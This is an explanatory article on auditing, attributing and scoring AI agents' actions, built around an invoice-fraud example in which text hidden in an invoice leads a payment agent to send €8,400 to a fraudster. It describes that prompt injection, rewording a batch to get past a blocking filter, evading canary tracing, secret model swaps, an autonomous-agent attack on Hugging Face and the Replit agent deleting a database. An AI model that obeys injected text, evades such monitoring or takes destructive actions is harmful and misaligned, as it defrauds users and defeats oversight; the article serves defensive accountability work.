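A digital signature makes a log harder to rewrite. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it without relying on the system that stored the log. An intruder without the secret key can no longer rebuild the chain unnoticed. But whoever holds that key, which may include Ledger's team, can still alter the log and sign the new version.

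Kühlewind and Birkholz would therefore have a service separate from the agent keep the records. This service would also register important records with a *transparency log*, an append-only register that returns a receipt for each one. The receipt proves that the record existed at that time with that content. A further safeguard, *attestation*, provides evidence of which software produced the record and how it was configured at the time.

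These methods protect an entry after it is written, but they don't make it true. If Ledger logs "account number verified" without checking the number, the hash and the signature will preserve a false statement. They also cannot recover an event that nobody logged. Comparing Ledger's records with the bank's is a better way to find false or missing entries.

### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues set out five conditions that a system must meet before an audit of it can reach a defensible conclusion:

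- *Action recoverability:* the log contains each relevant action in enough detail to reconstruct it. An entry that reads "payment submitted" but gives no account number fails this condition.
- *Lifecycle coverage:* the log includes retries, refusals, approvals and hand-offs. If a filter had blocked Ledger's first batch and Ledger had reworded and resubmitted it, a log of the final success alone would look clean.
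- *Policy checkability:* the log contains the facts needed to decide whether an action complied with a rule.
- *Responsibility attribution:* the auditor can trace the action back through every party in the chain.
- *Evidence integrity:* the auditor can tell whether someone has changed the log.

All five are necessary, and the other four depend on integrity, because an auditor cannot rely on even a complete log if someone may have rewritten it. Only two of the approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

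They found that one missing field can make a rule undecidable, meaning that an auditor cannot tell from the log whether someone followed it. This happens when the field is missing from every logged step that could help settle the question. For example, checking the rule that staff confirm changed account numbers by phone requires the old number, the new number and a record of the call. If no step records phone calls, the auditor cannot tell whether staff followed the rule for any changed account.

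Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it means that a company should list the fields its rules require before it designs its logs, because an auditor cannot add a field to events that have already happened. The proposition applies to rules that a machine can check, such as "a phone call preceded the payment", but does not help with a duty to take reasonable care.

### What a working system recorded

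Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program placed between an agent's model and its tools. Before each tool call runs, Aegis extracts the text in the request, looks for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide, and writes a signed, hash-chained record.

Over 1,000 consecutive calls, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds in 99 percent of calls. A language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond, so a user would not notice the difference. Aegis also blocked all 48 hand-picked attacks and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2 percent). If the same rate applied to payments that Ledger submitted one at a time, 40 payments a week would produce a false alarm about every two weeks. The delay measurements are more dependable than the attack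 result, because 48 chosen attacks are a poor guide to what Aegis would miss in use.

The results for attribution were weaker. Aegis recorded which agent made each call and in which session, but not the full chain of parties that led to the call. In Dana's case, it would have stored Ledger's request with the stranger's account number in it, but not that Reader had supplied the number.

### Linking the records of several parties

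Kühlewind and Birkholz try to recover the whole chain by having every party record its own part. They propose four types of record, which the invoice example would fill as follows:

- An *interaction record* contains Dana's request to pay the week's invoices, and another contains her approval of the batch.
- A *delegation record* shows that Ledger gave Reader permission to read invoices, with any time limit.
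- An *action record* describes Ledger's submission of the batch as the bank received it.
- An *authorisation transition record* notes each change in permission, such as the moment when Dana's approval allowed the payments to go out.

Each record includes a reference to the event that led to it and an identifier shared by the whole job. The auditor can follow the references from the bank's action record back to Dana's request. The shared identifier also leads to the delegation record that names Reader, which the bank's token could not show. Because the bank writes its own record, the auditor does not have to rely on Ledger's account of what it submitted.

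The system still depends on cooperation. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that it cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. It also creates a privacy problem, because prompts often contain confidential information and a shared identifier reveals who took part in a job and roughly how large the job was. They suggest registering only a hash of a conversation and keeping the text elsewhere.

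### The state of the standards

Dana's employer, Ledger's supplier and the bank could link their records only if they all used the same format, and no such format has become a standard. The table shows the progress of the main proposals.

In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session to form a working group on agent auditing. Kühlewind explained that existing logs and login systems each capture one aspect of what happened, with no common way to connect a user's intent to the delegation chain and the resulting action. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026, but Kühlewind and Birkholz continued the work without a working group and published a revised draft of their architecture in September.

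Two other drafts would fix parts of token exchange. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to preserve and check the chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain each party can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) would make the actor entry consistent across several kinds of token and add a label for the type of actor, so that a service could tell an AI agent from other software.

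| Work | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | January 2020 | IETF Proposed Standard |
| South | October 2025 | Advisory paper for the OpenID Foundation |
| McGuinness | April 2026 | Individual draft, due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed |
| Prasad and colleagues | June 2026 | Draft, due to expire on 17 December 2026 unless renewed |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | September 2026 | Individual draft, due to expire on 11 March 2027 unless renewed |

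South recommends that agents act "on behalf of" users instead of impersonating them, and that each agent have its own identity and proof of what the user has allowed. Existing OAuth methods work well when the agent and the service belong to one organisation and the user is present. They may fall short when a task continues after the user has left or crosses organisations, as Ledger's payments do between the employer and the bank. South also warns that agents operating a website through its visual interface bypass these controls. Ledger uses the bank's website, so a delegation token would help only if the bank offered a channel that accepts one.

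Another group of designs avoids a central authorisation server. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) give each agent an identifier based on its own cryptographic key, and tie its actions to a responsible person for a limited time. The tokens described above can identify Ledger correctly even if someone has secretly replaced the model that runs under that name. To detect such a swap, this scheme adds a fingerprint of the model and another of its usual behaviour. Ramil and colleagues prove that the scheme has certain security properties under stated assumptions, but the proofs do not show how well a behavioural fingerprint would distinguish a replaced model from the original model handling unfamiliar work.

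### Authority, direction and intent

If Dana's employer and the bank had adopted all of this before the invoice arrived, the auditor could quickly establish that Dana requested the payments, that Ledger passed the invoices to Reader and later submitted the batch, and that Dana released it. Every token and signature would be valid. The €8,400 would still have gone to the stranger, because each party used a permission it had.

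These records are strong evidence of who authorised and executed each step, but they do not show that the fraudster chose the account number. The auditor still has to trace the number to the hidden text in the invoice.

The records are also limited evidence of what Dana wanted. South observes that a click or a completed form in ordinary software expresses a clear intention, whereas an agent has to interpret loose instructions and material such as a scanned invoice. A signed record can prove that Dana wrote "pay the week's invoices", but an investigator would still have to interpret whether those words covered a payment to a new account. If the investigator mistook her signature approving the batch for proof of intent, the case against her would be as wrong as one based on the bank's old log, even though it would look stronger.

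## Attributing an action when the record is missing

The bank in the invoice example has only a login, a time and a batch of payments, with no signed record and no token that names Ledger. An investigator with evidence like this may still want to know whether a person directed the action and, if an agent carried it out, whose agent it was. Timing, wording and browsing behaviour give some clues about whether a person was involved. Finding an agent's owner usually requires cooperation between the victim of a harmful action and the company that runs the agent's model, because each holds only part of the evidence.

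### When both explanations fit

Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, argue that an outside observer cannot tell from a single post whether an agent acted on its own or followed a person's instructions. Their example is Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where every account belongs to an AI agent. People take part only through agents they configure, and the instructions they give those agents stay private.

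The argument has four steps:

1. A person can give an agent any instructions in private, before the observer starts watching.
2. Instructions can specify a post's topic, style, community and approximate time. For any post that an agent wrote on its own, some set of instructions would therefore have produced the same post.
3. The observer sees the post's text, timing, community, votes and replies, but not the instructions.
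4. The same observations fit both explanations, so the observer cannot determine which is true.

Statisticians call a quantity *non-identifiable* when no analysis of the available observations can determine it. Zerhoudi and colleagues present their claim of non-identifiability as a conjecture and support it with a construction that treats each post as either autonomous or directed. Real instructions range from "be helpful" to a dictated text with a posting time, but they reason that a finer scale would not help if an observer cannot tell the two extremes apart.

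The construction rules out certainty, but it does not show that both explanations are equally likely. By Bayes' rule,

P(directed | post) / P(autonomous | post) = [P(post | directed) / P(post | autonomous)] × [P(directed) / P(autonomous)]

If directed agents were ten times as likely as undirected ones to write a certain advertisement, and people directed half of all posts, the odds would be ten to one that a person directed it. But the observer knows neither value. Operators can write any instructions they like, and no one has a set of Moltbook posts with known origins from which to estimate the probabilities.

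Very fast reactions are an exception. If an agent comments on an unexpected event sooner than a person could have written and sent an instruction, the comment is more likely to be autonomous. A slower comment could be either autonomous or dictated. Even a fast reaction only makes it unlikely that a person dictated that particular comment. The operator may have told the agent weeks earlier to respond at once to any news of that kind.

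The conjecture also assumes that the instructions stay hidden, and Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could partly solve the problem by disclosing them. Dana's employer can read what she told Ledger, so it is much better placed than the bank to attribute an action. The two labels leave out actions that an outsider's text steers, as do Gruber and Hilgert's four classes of agent action.

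Groups of accounts can still differ measurably. Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked 46,872 agents by signals such as a verified e-mail address and reputation on the site. The top 40 percent averaged 2.71 upvotes and the bottom 40 percent averaged 1.73. But these signals measure an account's standing, so the comparison does not show how many posts people directed in either group.

### Timing on Moltbook

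In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones by the timing of their posts. Moltbook's agents run on OpenClaw, the assistant whose files Gruber and Hilgert examined. OpenClaw wakes an agent at set intervals, which Moltbook's configuration file puts at four hours or more. The agent reads the site, decides whether to post and goes dormant again. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals, and that prompting by a person would make those intervals less regular.

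Li measured regularity with the *coefficient of variation* (CoV) of the intervals between an account's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

An account with intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. An account with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean but a CoV above 1. Li read a CoV below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a CoV above 1 as a sign of human influence.

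| Category | CoV | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very regular | Below 0.3 | 584 | 5.9% |
| Regular | 0.3 to 0.5 | 926 | 9.4% |
| Mixed | 0.5 to 1.0 | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Irregular | 1.0 to 2.0 | 3,722 | 37.8% |
| Very irregular | Above 2.0 | 1,665 | 16.9% |

On this reading, 15.3 percent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts were autonomous and 54.8 percent were human-influenced. The other 82 percent of accounts in the study had posted too little to classify, so the 1,510 accounts in the two regular categories make up less than 3 percent of the total.

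Li did not know for any account whether a person was prompting it, so the main test of the method was an outage. After a security breach on 31 January, Moltbook went offline until 3 February and reset every agent's login token. Among the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concluded that the human-operated agents had returned first, which would support the classification. (Li puts the outage at about 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.)

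The order in which the agents returned is weaker evidence than it seems. After the reset, a person had to log each agent in again by hand, including agents that otherwise ran by themselves, so the order shows whose operators noticed the restart first. Attentive operators may also prompt their agents more often, which gives the result some value, but it does not reveal who directed the posts. Li's accounts of the restart also conflict. In one passage, Li writes that the regular agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before people returned, and that 47.9 percent of active accounts looked autonomous between 3 and 6 February.

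The outage may have created some of the irregularity. Li describes removing intervals shorter than one second but doesn't mention removing the gap that the outage caused. An account that posted exactly every four hours for ten intervals, and then once after 44 hours, would have a CoV of about 1.5, and Li's method would classify it as human-influenced. Accounts that posted before the outage and soon after it are most exposed to this error. The comparison figure is also uncertain, because 36.9 percent is well below the 54.8 percent in the final classification. With the higher figure as the baseline, the early returners would stand out less.

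Other evidence does not settle what the timing of posts means. In the abstract of the first version, posted on 7 February, Li claimed that timing "converges" with independent content, ownership and network indicators. In the second version, which used more data, Li found no significant association between timing and either content markers (p = 0.20) or the owner's profile (p = 0.42). The strength of association was 0.04 in both cases, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li now interprets the three signals as measuring different aspects of human involvement. That may be true, but signals unrelated to timing cannot confirm what timing means. A separate analysis gives the method modest support, since posts from irregular accounts were concentrated in promotional and spam topics.

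Regular timing is also an imperfect sign of autonomy, because an agent may not post every time it checks the site. Suppose an agent checks every four hours and posts at each check with probability p, independently of what it did before. The CoV of its intervals is then √(1 − p). If it posts at half of its checks, the CoV is 0.71 and the agent falls into the mixed category, although no one intervened. Skipped posts cannot raise the CoV above 1, so they do not explain the irregular accounts, but they could make Li's count of autonomous accounts too low.

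Scripts could have the opposite effect, making text that a person dictated look autonomous. An agent that wakes every four hours makes at most six checks a day, yet the median account in Li's autonomous group posted 11.3 times a day. An agent could post several times per check, but then the intervals between its posts would be uneven. Many of these accounts may have run on another timer, such as an operator's script. Li found comparable automation among commenters, where four accounts produced 32 percent of the comments in the first dataset. When two of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds, which Li treated as evidence of human coordination.

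Li disagrees with Zerhoudi and colleagues less than the wording of their papers suggests. The conjecture by Zerhoudi and colleagues is about single posts and allows groups of accounts to differ, while Li classifies accounts by their pattern over at least five posts. An account can be mostly human-driven even if no one can prove that a person directed any particular post.

They do conflict when Li uses an account's label to explain a particular post. Li traced six viral themes, including claims of consciousness and a mock religion called Crustafarianism, to the first account to post about each. Three of these accounts were irregular, one was mixed, and Li could not classify two by timing. Li concluded that people had probably staged most of these themes. But the agent behind an irregular account may have written the famous post unprompted, and the conjecture applies to this kind of inference.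 People may also have written some of the posts themselves, because the security flaw let them post directly as any agent.

### Recovering authorship from text

An agent's developers can prepare for missing records by building a signal into the text the agent writes. A language model scores every possible next *token* (a word or part of a word) and picks one partly at random. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) give each agent a secret key and use it to raise some of these scores slightly and lower others. Which scores they raise or lower depends on the key and the preceding words.

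An auditor with a register of all the keys can later compare the text with each agent's pattern. For agent a, the auditor averages the match x(a) over a window of w tokens starting at position t:

f(t, a) = (1/w) × [x(a) at token t + … + x(a) at token t + w − 1]

The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that passage. A lasting change in how clearly the leading agent stands out may mark a boundary between authors.

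In tests with four to six agents, this method assigned 81.8 to 86.7 percent of tokens to the right agent from the text alone. Two language models guessing from the wording reached at most 32.1 percent. Existing watermarking methods, adapted to use a separate key for each agent, reached 74.4 to 84.2 percent. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having any keyed signal. The signal did not measurably reduce the agents' accuracy on arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

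Nian and colleagues also tested whether the signal could help identify the agent responsible for a failed task. With the agents' names in the transcript, three existing diagnostic methods identified the right agent in 35.2 to 54.3 percent of cases. When the researchers removed the names, accuracy fell to between 0 and 4.2 percent. Using the signal to recover the missing identities raised it to between 21.5 and 24.5 percent, so an auditor who assigned blame this way would still be wrong about three times in four. These figures are not directly comparable with the token accuracy of above 80 percent, because they measure a harder task on different data.

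The method must be arranged in advance, because each agent has to add its signal while writing and the auditor has to hold the keys. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and Nian and colleagues did not test agents that try to remove or forge it. In *Auditable Agents*, they say that this kind of recovery cannot replace good logging.

It would help little with Dana's invoice. The signal depends on the model having several suitable tokens to choose from, and an agent that copies an account number has almost no choice.

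### Detecting an agent in a browser session

Banks ask a narrower question, whether a person or an agent is operating an account at a given moment. Socure, which sells identity checks, offers software that looks for agents in browser sessions, including agents that do not declare themselves. Help Net Security's *Socure links AI agents to verified people and businesses* reports the company's claim that it identified named consumer agents such as Muse with 99.99 percent accuracy, using 700 behavioural variables.

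This figure comes from the vendor's own controlled laboratory tests. It covers agents that Socure knew and could name, and the report gives no separate false-alarm rate for human sessions. Performance could be much worse on unfamiliar agents or on customers with unusual browsing habits. Socure's software returns a confidence score with reasons instead of a yes or no, because a person and an agent can hand control back and forth during one session.

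Even a very accurate detector can wrongly flag many people if agents are rare. Suppose that 2 percent of a bank's sessions are agents, and that its detector catches 99 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of human sessions. Out of 10,000 sessions:

- 200 are agents, and the detector flags 198 of them.
- 9,800 are human, and the detector flags 98 of them.
- The human share of flagged sessions is 98 / (198 + 98), or about 33 percent.

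A third of the customers the bank stopped for using an agent would therefore have been browsing for themselves. The same detector's flags would be wrong only about 4 percent of the time if 20 percent of sessions were agents, but about 83 percent of the time if 0.2 percent were. To know how likely a flag is to be right, a bank needs an estimate of how common agents are among its own customers, as well as the detector's two error rates.

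Even a correct flag would not show whether Dana had asked for the payment.

### Finding the owner of an agent

An organisation may know that an agent harmed it without knowing whose agent it was. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, faced this problem in July 2026. It detected and contained an attack by autonomous agents and began to reconstruct what they had done on its systems. OpenAI, whose agents they were, separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations connected. Hugging Face had evidence of the harm, but the attack traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI, which had the evidence of where the agents came from.

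Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect such evidence when an agent's model runs at a *vendor*, a company that sells access to the model. They call the person or organisation that deploys an agent its *operator*. They also assume that an *authority* recognised by the vendor, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, acts for the victim.

| Party | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
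| Victim | Evidence of what the agent did | The vendor and account behind the agent |
| Authority | A way to place text where the agent will read it, and the time the agent read it | The agent's calls to its model |
| Vendor | Logs of each model input and output, with the time, session and account | The agent's actions in the outside world |
| Operator | The account, the agent's instructions and its tools | The authority's choice of markers |

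The authority places a marker, which Chocron and colleagues call a *canary*, in something the agent will read. When the agent passes that material to its model, the marker enters the vendor's logs. Suppose the fraudster in Dana's case uses an agent to send false invoices and answer questions about them. The search would have four steps:

1. The authority chooses one or more markers and keeps the choice secret. It replies to the agent's e-mail with a message that contains them, for instance a made-up reference code.
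2. It notes when the agent read the message, and sends the markers and a narrow time window to each vendor that takes part.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and counts how many of the markers appear in each.
4. The vendor ranks the sessions that reach an agreed threshold. It can then warn or suspend the account, or pass the result to the authority for legal proceedings.

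The authority does not need the operator's help, and the vendor does not show the authority unrelated customers' conversations. If the agent does not accept messages, the authority has to predict which page or file the agent will open next and place the marker there. If the prediction is wrong, the agent never reads the marker and the search finds nothing.

A reference code is easy to search for. In the experiments, the vendor's search recovered every code the researchers placed in a conversation. But an operator who wants to avoid detection can use software to rewrite all incoming text and remove such codes. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use *semantic canaries*, which are features of the content itself, such as a caller's mood or the purpose and layout of a web page. A trained classifier looks for them in the logs. Each feature is common, so the authority picks a secret combination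 of k features and the vendor requires at least m of them to appear.

The table gives the results with five features. In the "targeted rewriting" column, the operator knows the full catalogue of possible features but not which ones the authority chose.

| Setting | Features required | Found, no evasion | Found after paraphrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
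|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Security exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

An informed operator can thus defeat the method in most conversations at this setting. Chocron and colleagues argue that evasion lowers the quality of the agent's messages, because the agent needs the features that the operator removes. With nine features per conversation, targeted rewriting doubled the length of messages and removed 28 percent of the names in them, and the vendor still found 84.7 percent of marked conversations. A scammer may accept that loss of quality to avoid exposure.

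The false matches raise the same base-rate problem as session detection. If 10,000 unmarked conversations were active during the time window, a 1.5 percent error rate would produce about 150 innocent matches alongside the one the authority wants. A stricter test, which required six of nine features, wrongly matched 0.2 percent and would leave about 20 innocent matches, but it found only 79 percent of marked conversations. A second round with new markers could reduce the list further if the errors in the two rounds were independent, which Chocron and colleagues did not test. They treat the result as a list of candidates for review, and no vendor should suspend an account because of one match.

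The experiments have other weaknesses. They used synthetic conversations, and the false-match rate for the security exercises came from only 150 sessions. In the web and security tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The protocol also does not work for an agent whose operator runs the model on private hardware, and it depends on the vendor being honest and keeping its logs.

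Tracing the agent leads to an account. If the fraudster had opened that account with stolen details, the investigation would have to continue from there. There would be no agent to trace if the fraudster had typed the invoice by hand.

### Anonymous agents with a route to their owners

Another approach is to register the owner before anything goes wrong and hide the owner's name from everyone the agent deals with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a national system in China that works this way. They belong to organisations involved in the system. They wrote before its public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, so they report no results from use. By their account, the law makes registration voluntary, although services can require it.

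The system divides the link between an agent and its owner between two government agencies, an arrangement that He and colleagues call *split-knowledge binding*. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity, including with a face scan, and gives the State Information Center a reference number for that person. The number stays the same for that person at the Center but would be different at any other organisation. The Center then connects it to the person's agent. Afterwards:

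- The ministry can connect the reference number to the person, but does not know about the agent.
- The Center can connect the reference number to the agent, but does not know who the person is.
- The agent holds a credential proving that it has a verified owner, without the owner's name or the reference number.

A service that checks this credential learns only that a verified person is behind the agent, whereas OAuth delegation tokens name the user. The service keeps a record of each call it verified. If the agent causes harm, a legal authority starts from that record and orders the Center to hand over the reference number. It then orders the ministry to identify the person, so only the legal authority sees both the record of the call and the person's identity.

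Owners gain protection from businesses, because a shop or platform cannot sell or leak a name it never received. Someone who broke into one agency's database would get only half of the link. Each trace also takes two legal orders and can leave a record at both agencies. But victims cannot identify an agent's owner without the state's help. A service can also connect all the calls that one agent makes to it, even without knowing whose agent it is.

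The protection against the state is much weaker. He and colleagues acknowledge that a government able to compel both agencies can identify any registered owner, and that only law and procedure prevent it from doing so. The Ministry of Public Security, which holds the identity half, also oversees China's police, so it may also be the one requesting the other half when the police investigate an agent. The system does not notify the person, and no single body can currently combine the two agencies' logs to check whether a trace was proper.

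A cryptographic design could require several parties to cooperate to decode an identity. He et al. concede that this would resist abuse better, but they chose the institutional split because the ministry's identity service already worked that way and because managing shared keys across a country would be difficult. In their own framework, hiding identities from businesses while the state holds the key is defensible only where courts can restrain the state. They leave open whether China meets that condition, which is the most important question about the design.

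A trace can also end at the wrong person. Someone might pay or pressure another person to register an agent, and the system would then correctly identify an owner who had little to do with the harm. Sub-agents that use the same connection as their parent share its key, so the system cannot distinguish Reader's actions from Ledger's. If Dana had registered Ledger, a trace of the €8,400 payment would lead only to her, and the bank already knows her.

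## What a trust score measures

Once Dana's employer knows who took part in the €8,400 payment, it has to decide how much to rely on Dana, Ledger and Reader next week. Developers offer trust scores to guide decisions like this. But two scores with the same name can measure different things, and a high value is good on some scales and bad on others.

### Five things called trust

*Reliance* is how far one party depends on another without checking. Dana relied heavily on Ledger when she released 40 payments after 12 seconds. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) uses "trust" for a person's decision or disposition to rely on a system, and "trustworthiness" for the properties that would justify that reliance. According to *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025), some philosophers argue that people can trust only other people and merely rely on machines. An auditor does not need to settle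 that dispute, because reliance is enough to explain why nobody checked the account number.

Researchers can measure reliance by counting how often one party checks another. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents worked in teams and could spend part of a limited budget on verifying a teammate. The agent that never came to trust its teammates lost in every adverse scenario, almost always because of a penalty for indecision. Reliance can therefore be too low as well as too high. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) use the term *trust calibration* for matching trust in a party to its true capabilities.

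*Reliability* is how consistently a party does a given task correctly and within its limits. Test results are evidence of reliability, but a single run can mislead. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested five agent configurations on 108 tasks in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*. Depending on the configuration, 18 to 46 percent of the tasks changed score bands over five runs.

*Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (2025) defines *reputation* as a group's shared opinion of a party. Reputation can be a poor guide to reliability. One example is the ratings on ERC-8004, a protocol that lets agents register on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and lets their clients rate them. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined the ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. The ratings had no common scale, and few came with proof that the reviewer had dealt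 with the agent. Between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, behaved like coordinated fake accounts. On two of the three blockchains, removing their ratings left more than three-quarters of the rated agents with no valid rating.

*Permission* is what a system lets a party do. Dana is allowed to release payments because her job requires it, but that isn't evidence that she checks them carefully. Ledger got the same permission with her password, before anyone had seen how it would behave.

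*Risk* here means the harm a party could do if it failed or if someone else gained control of it. A reliable agent can still be high-risk, because its rare failures could be very harmful. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (Mo, Kang and colleagues, 2025) treats trust and risk as separate systems that affect each other, since people are less willing to trust when they have more to lose.

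### Two numbers in KYA

KYA ("Know Your Agents") is open-source software that scores the parties in a company's agent systems, logs what they do and enforces rules. The paper *KYA* (Quadri, 2026) describes two main scores, both from 0 to 100. The *static risk score* estimates the harm an agent could do, based on its configuration, so a high value is bad. The *trust score* starts at 50 and falls when the software logs a signal such as a refused tool call, so a high value is good. Because the trust score depends on recorded misconduct and does not rise when an agent works well, it is at best an indirect estimate of reliability. A new agent with sweeping powers could score 90 for risk and 50 for trust, since the two scores measure different things.

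KYA keeps trust scores for people, agents and service accounts (automated jobs with their own login) in a single table. Each row identifies the organisation, the kind of party and the party itself. Dana, Ledger and Reader would each have a row, and the same code would update all three. Quadri contrasts this with systems that score only agents or that score people separately. But two parties with the same score may not be equally reliable. If Dana and Reader both have a score of 50, the employer may know only that neither has lost any points yet.

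### What the score belongs to

A KYA trust score belongs to a named party, whereas a static risk score describes one configuration of an agent. If Ledger's supplier replaces the model that runs it, KYA can recalculate the static score, but Ledger keeps the trust score based on the old model's behavior. KYA also computes a fingerprint of 18 fields in an agent's definition, including its instructions, tools and model. The fingerprint alerts the company to a declared change, but not if the provider changes the model and keeps its name.

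A score could also rate a person and an agent as a pair. Ledger may be safe with a colleague who checks every account number against earlier invoices, and unsafe with someone who releases 40 payments in one click. KYA has no row in its table for such a pair, so it would have to record the problem against Dana, Ledger or both.

The narrowest option is to score a single action. A score for the €8,400 payment could reflect the new account number, which a general score for Ledger could not. But the payment's score would be of little use in judging Ledger's next payment.

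### How KYA calculates static risk

Quadri's method resembles AIVSS, a scoring scheme for AI systems from the software security organisation OWASP. KYA first adds up points for each feature of the agent:

| Factor | Points | How KYA combines them |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 5 | Every agent gets it |
| Tools that change something | 4 each | Sum |
| Tools for administrators only | 8 each | Sum |
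| Human oversight | None 30, on the loop 15, hybrid 10, in the loop 0 | One value |
| Power to override | 12 | Added if present |
| Power to revert | 8 | Added if present |
| Write access | 6 | Added if present |
| Data sensitivity | Public 0, personal 15, health 30, up to top secret 60 | Highest only |
| Security capabilities | Read files 5, reach the network 10, run code 20, use a command shell 25, run containers 30 | Sum, at most 60 |
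| Origin of the agent | From built-in 0 to third-party 20 | Highest only |
| Type of model | From enterprise 0 to self-hosted 10 | Highest only |
| Possible extent of damage | Up to 30 | Sum |
| Where the agent runs | Development 0, staging 5, production 15, classified enclave 25 | Highest only |
| Length of the delegation chain | Up to 25 | Longest chain |
| Delegation to risky agents | Up to 25 | Sum, once there are enough observations |
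| Software supply chain | Up to 35 | Sum, plus extra for many dependencies |
| Sources of input | Web pages 15, user uploads 15, unknown 10, declared outside service 8 | Sum, plus extra for variety, at most 25 |
| Ownership, approval and age | For example, rejected in review 30 | Sum |
| Regulation | Depends on the regime | Strictest only |
| Audits and safety tests | Good evidence subtracts points, missing evidence adds them | Sum |
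| Unusual spending | Depends on the anomaly | Sum |

A person "in the loop" approves the agent's actions, and a person "on the loop" watches and can step in.

Points for data sensitivity come only from the most sensitive type of data an agent handles, while points for security capabilities are added together. An agent that handles both personal data (15) and health data (30) gets 30 points, because Quadri reasons that the health data already makes it a high-stakes agent. An agent that can run code (20) and use a command shell (25) gets 45, because each capability adds a way to do harm.

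KYA then multiplies the sum when the agent has a dangerous combination of features. Each combination *i* has a multiplier m(i) of at least 1, so a combination can never lower the score:

S = min(100, S_add × min(2.0, m(1) × m(2) × …))

S_add is the sum of the points. Quadri lists ten combinations, with multipliers from 1.15 to 1.5. If three applied, with multipliers of 1.5, 1.4 and 1.3, their product would be 2.73, but KYA would use 2.0.

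The final score falls into one of four categories: low (0 to 29), medium (30 to 59), high (60 to 84) or critical (85 to 100).

One of Quadri's test agents runs code and accepts input from users, with a person in the loop. Its points add up to 63, which rates as high. But prompt injection could make the agent run harmful code, so KYA multiplies the total by 1.5. The result is 94.5, which Quadri reports as 94, and the agent's rating rises to critical.

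To see how much the multipliers matter, Quadri scored six agents with and without them:

| Test agent | Sum of points | Multiplier | Final score | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, read-only | 34 | 1.00 | 34 | Medium |
| Passes work down an untrusted chain | 57 | 1.20 | 68 | Medium to high |
| Runs code with user input | 63 | 1.50 | 94 | High to critical |
| Self-hosted model with personal data | 64 | 1.20 | 77 | High |
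| Makes changes in production unsupervised | 86 | 1.30 | 100 | Critical |
| Modelled on the Replit agent | 100 | 1.95 | 100 | Critical |

The autonomous Replit agent deleted a database in July 2025. Two of the six agents changed category, and Quadri concludes that the multipliers matter mainly for agents of moderate risk. The comparison does not show that the new categories are more accurate. With a multiplier of 1.3, which KYA uses for unsupervised agents that make changes in production, the code-running agent would have scored 82 and stayed in the high category.

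### Checking scores against outcomes

Quadri took the weights from public literature on governance, internal tests with simulated attacks, and expert judgement. Nobody has calibrated them against real incidents, and Quadri calls doing so the most important future work. Because the weights are public, an auditor can work out why an agent scored 94, but not how likely that agent is to cause harm.

The explanations in Quadri's paper are not always consistent. Quadri gives a loan-review agent a score of 77 twice, once with 30 points for no human oversight and once with 10 points for hybrid oversight. The paper also labels another agent critical with a score of 84, although that category starts at 85.

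A configuration can also make an agent look safer than it is. Ledger would probably get 0 points for oversight because Dana approves each batch, and 30 if nobody did. That difference is as wide as the whole medium category, and Dana's 12-second approval on a screen without account numbers would be enough for the full reduction. KYA compares the declared form of oversight with the form used in each run, which could reveal missing approvals but not careless ones.

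Calibrating the score would take three steps:

1. The company defines the harm it wants to predict, such as a payment to an unauthorised account within 90 days.
2. It records each agent's score in advance, then counts the harmless runs as well as the harmful ones.
3. It compares the rate of harm across categories, and repeats the comparison on agents that it did not use to set the weights.

Checking a trust score against rare harms takes a lot of data. Suppose medium-risk agents misdirect 10 of 10,000 payments and high-risk agents misdirect 20 of 10,000. If the two groups were equally dangerous, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Supervision also complicates the comparison. If the company supervises critical-risk agents closely, they may cause less harm than medium-risk ones, and a useful score will look worthless unless the company accounts for the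 level of supervision.

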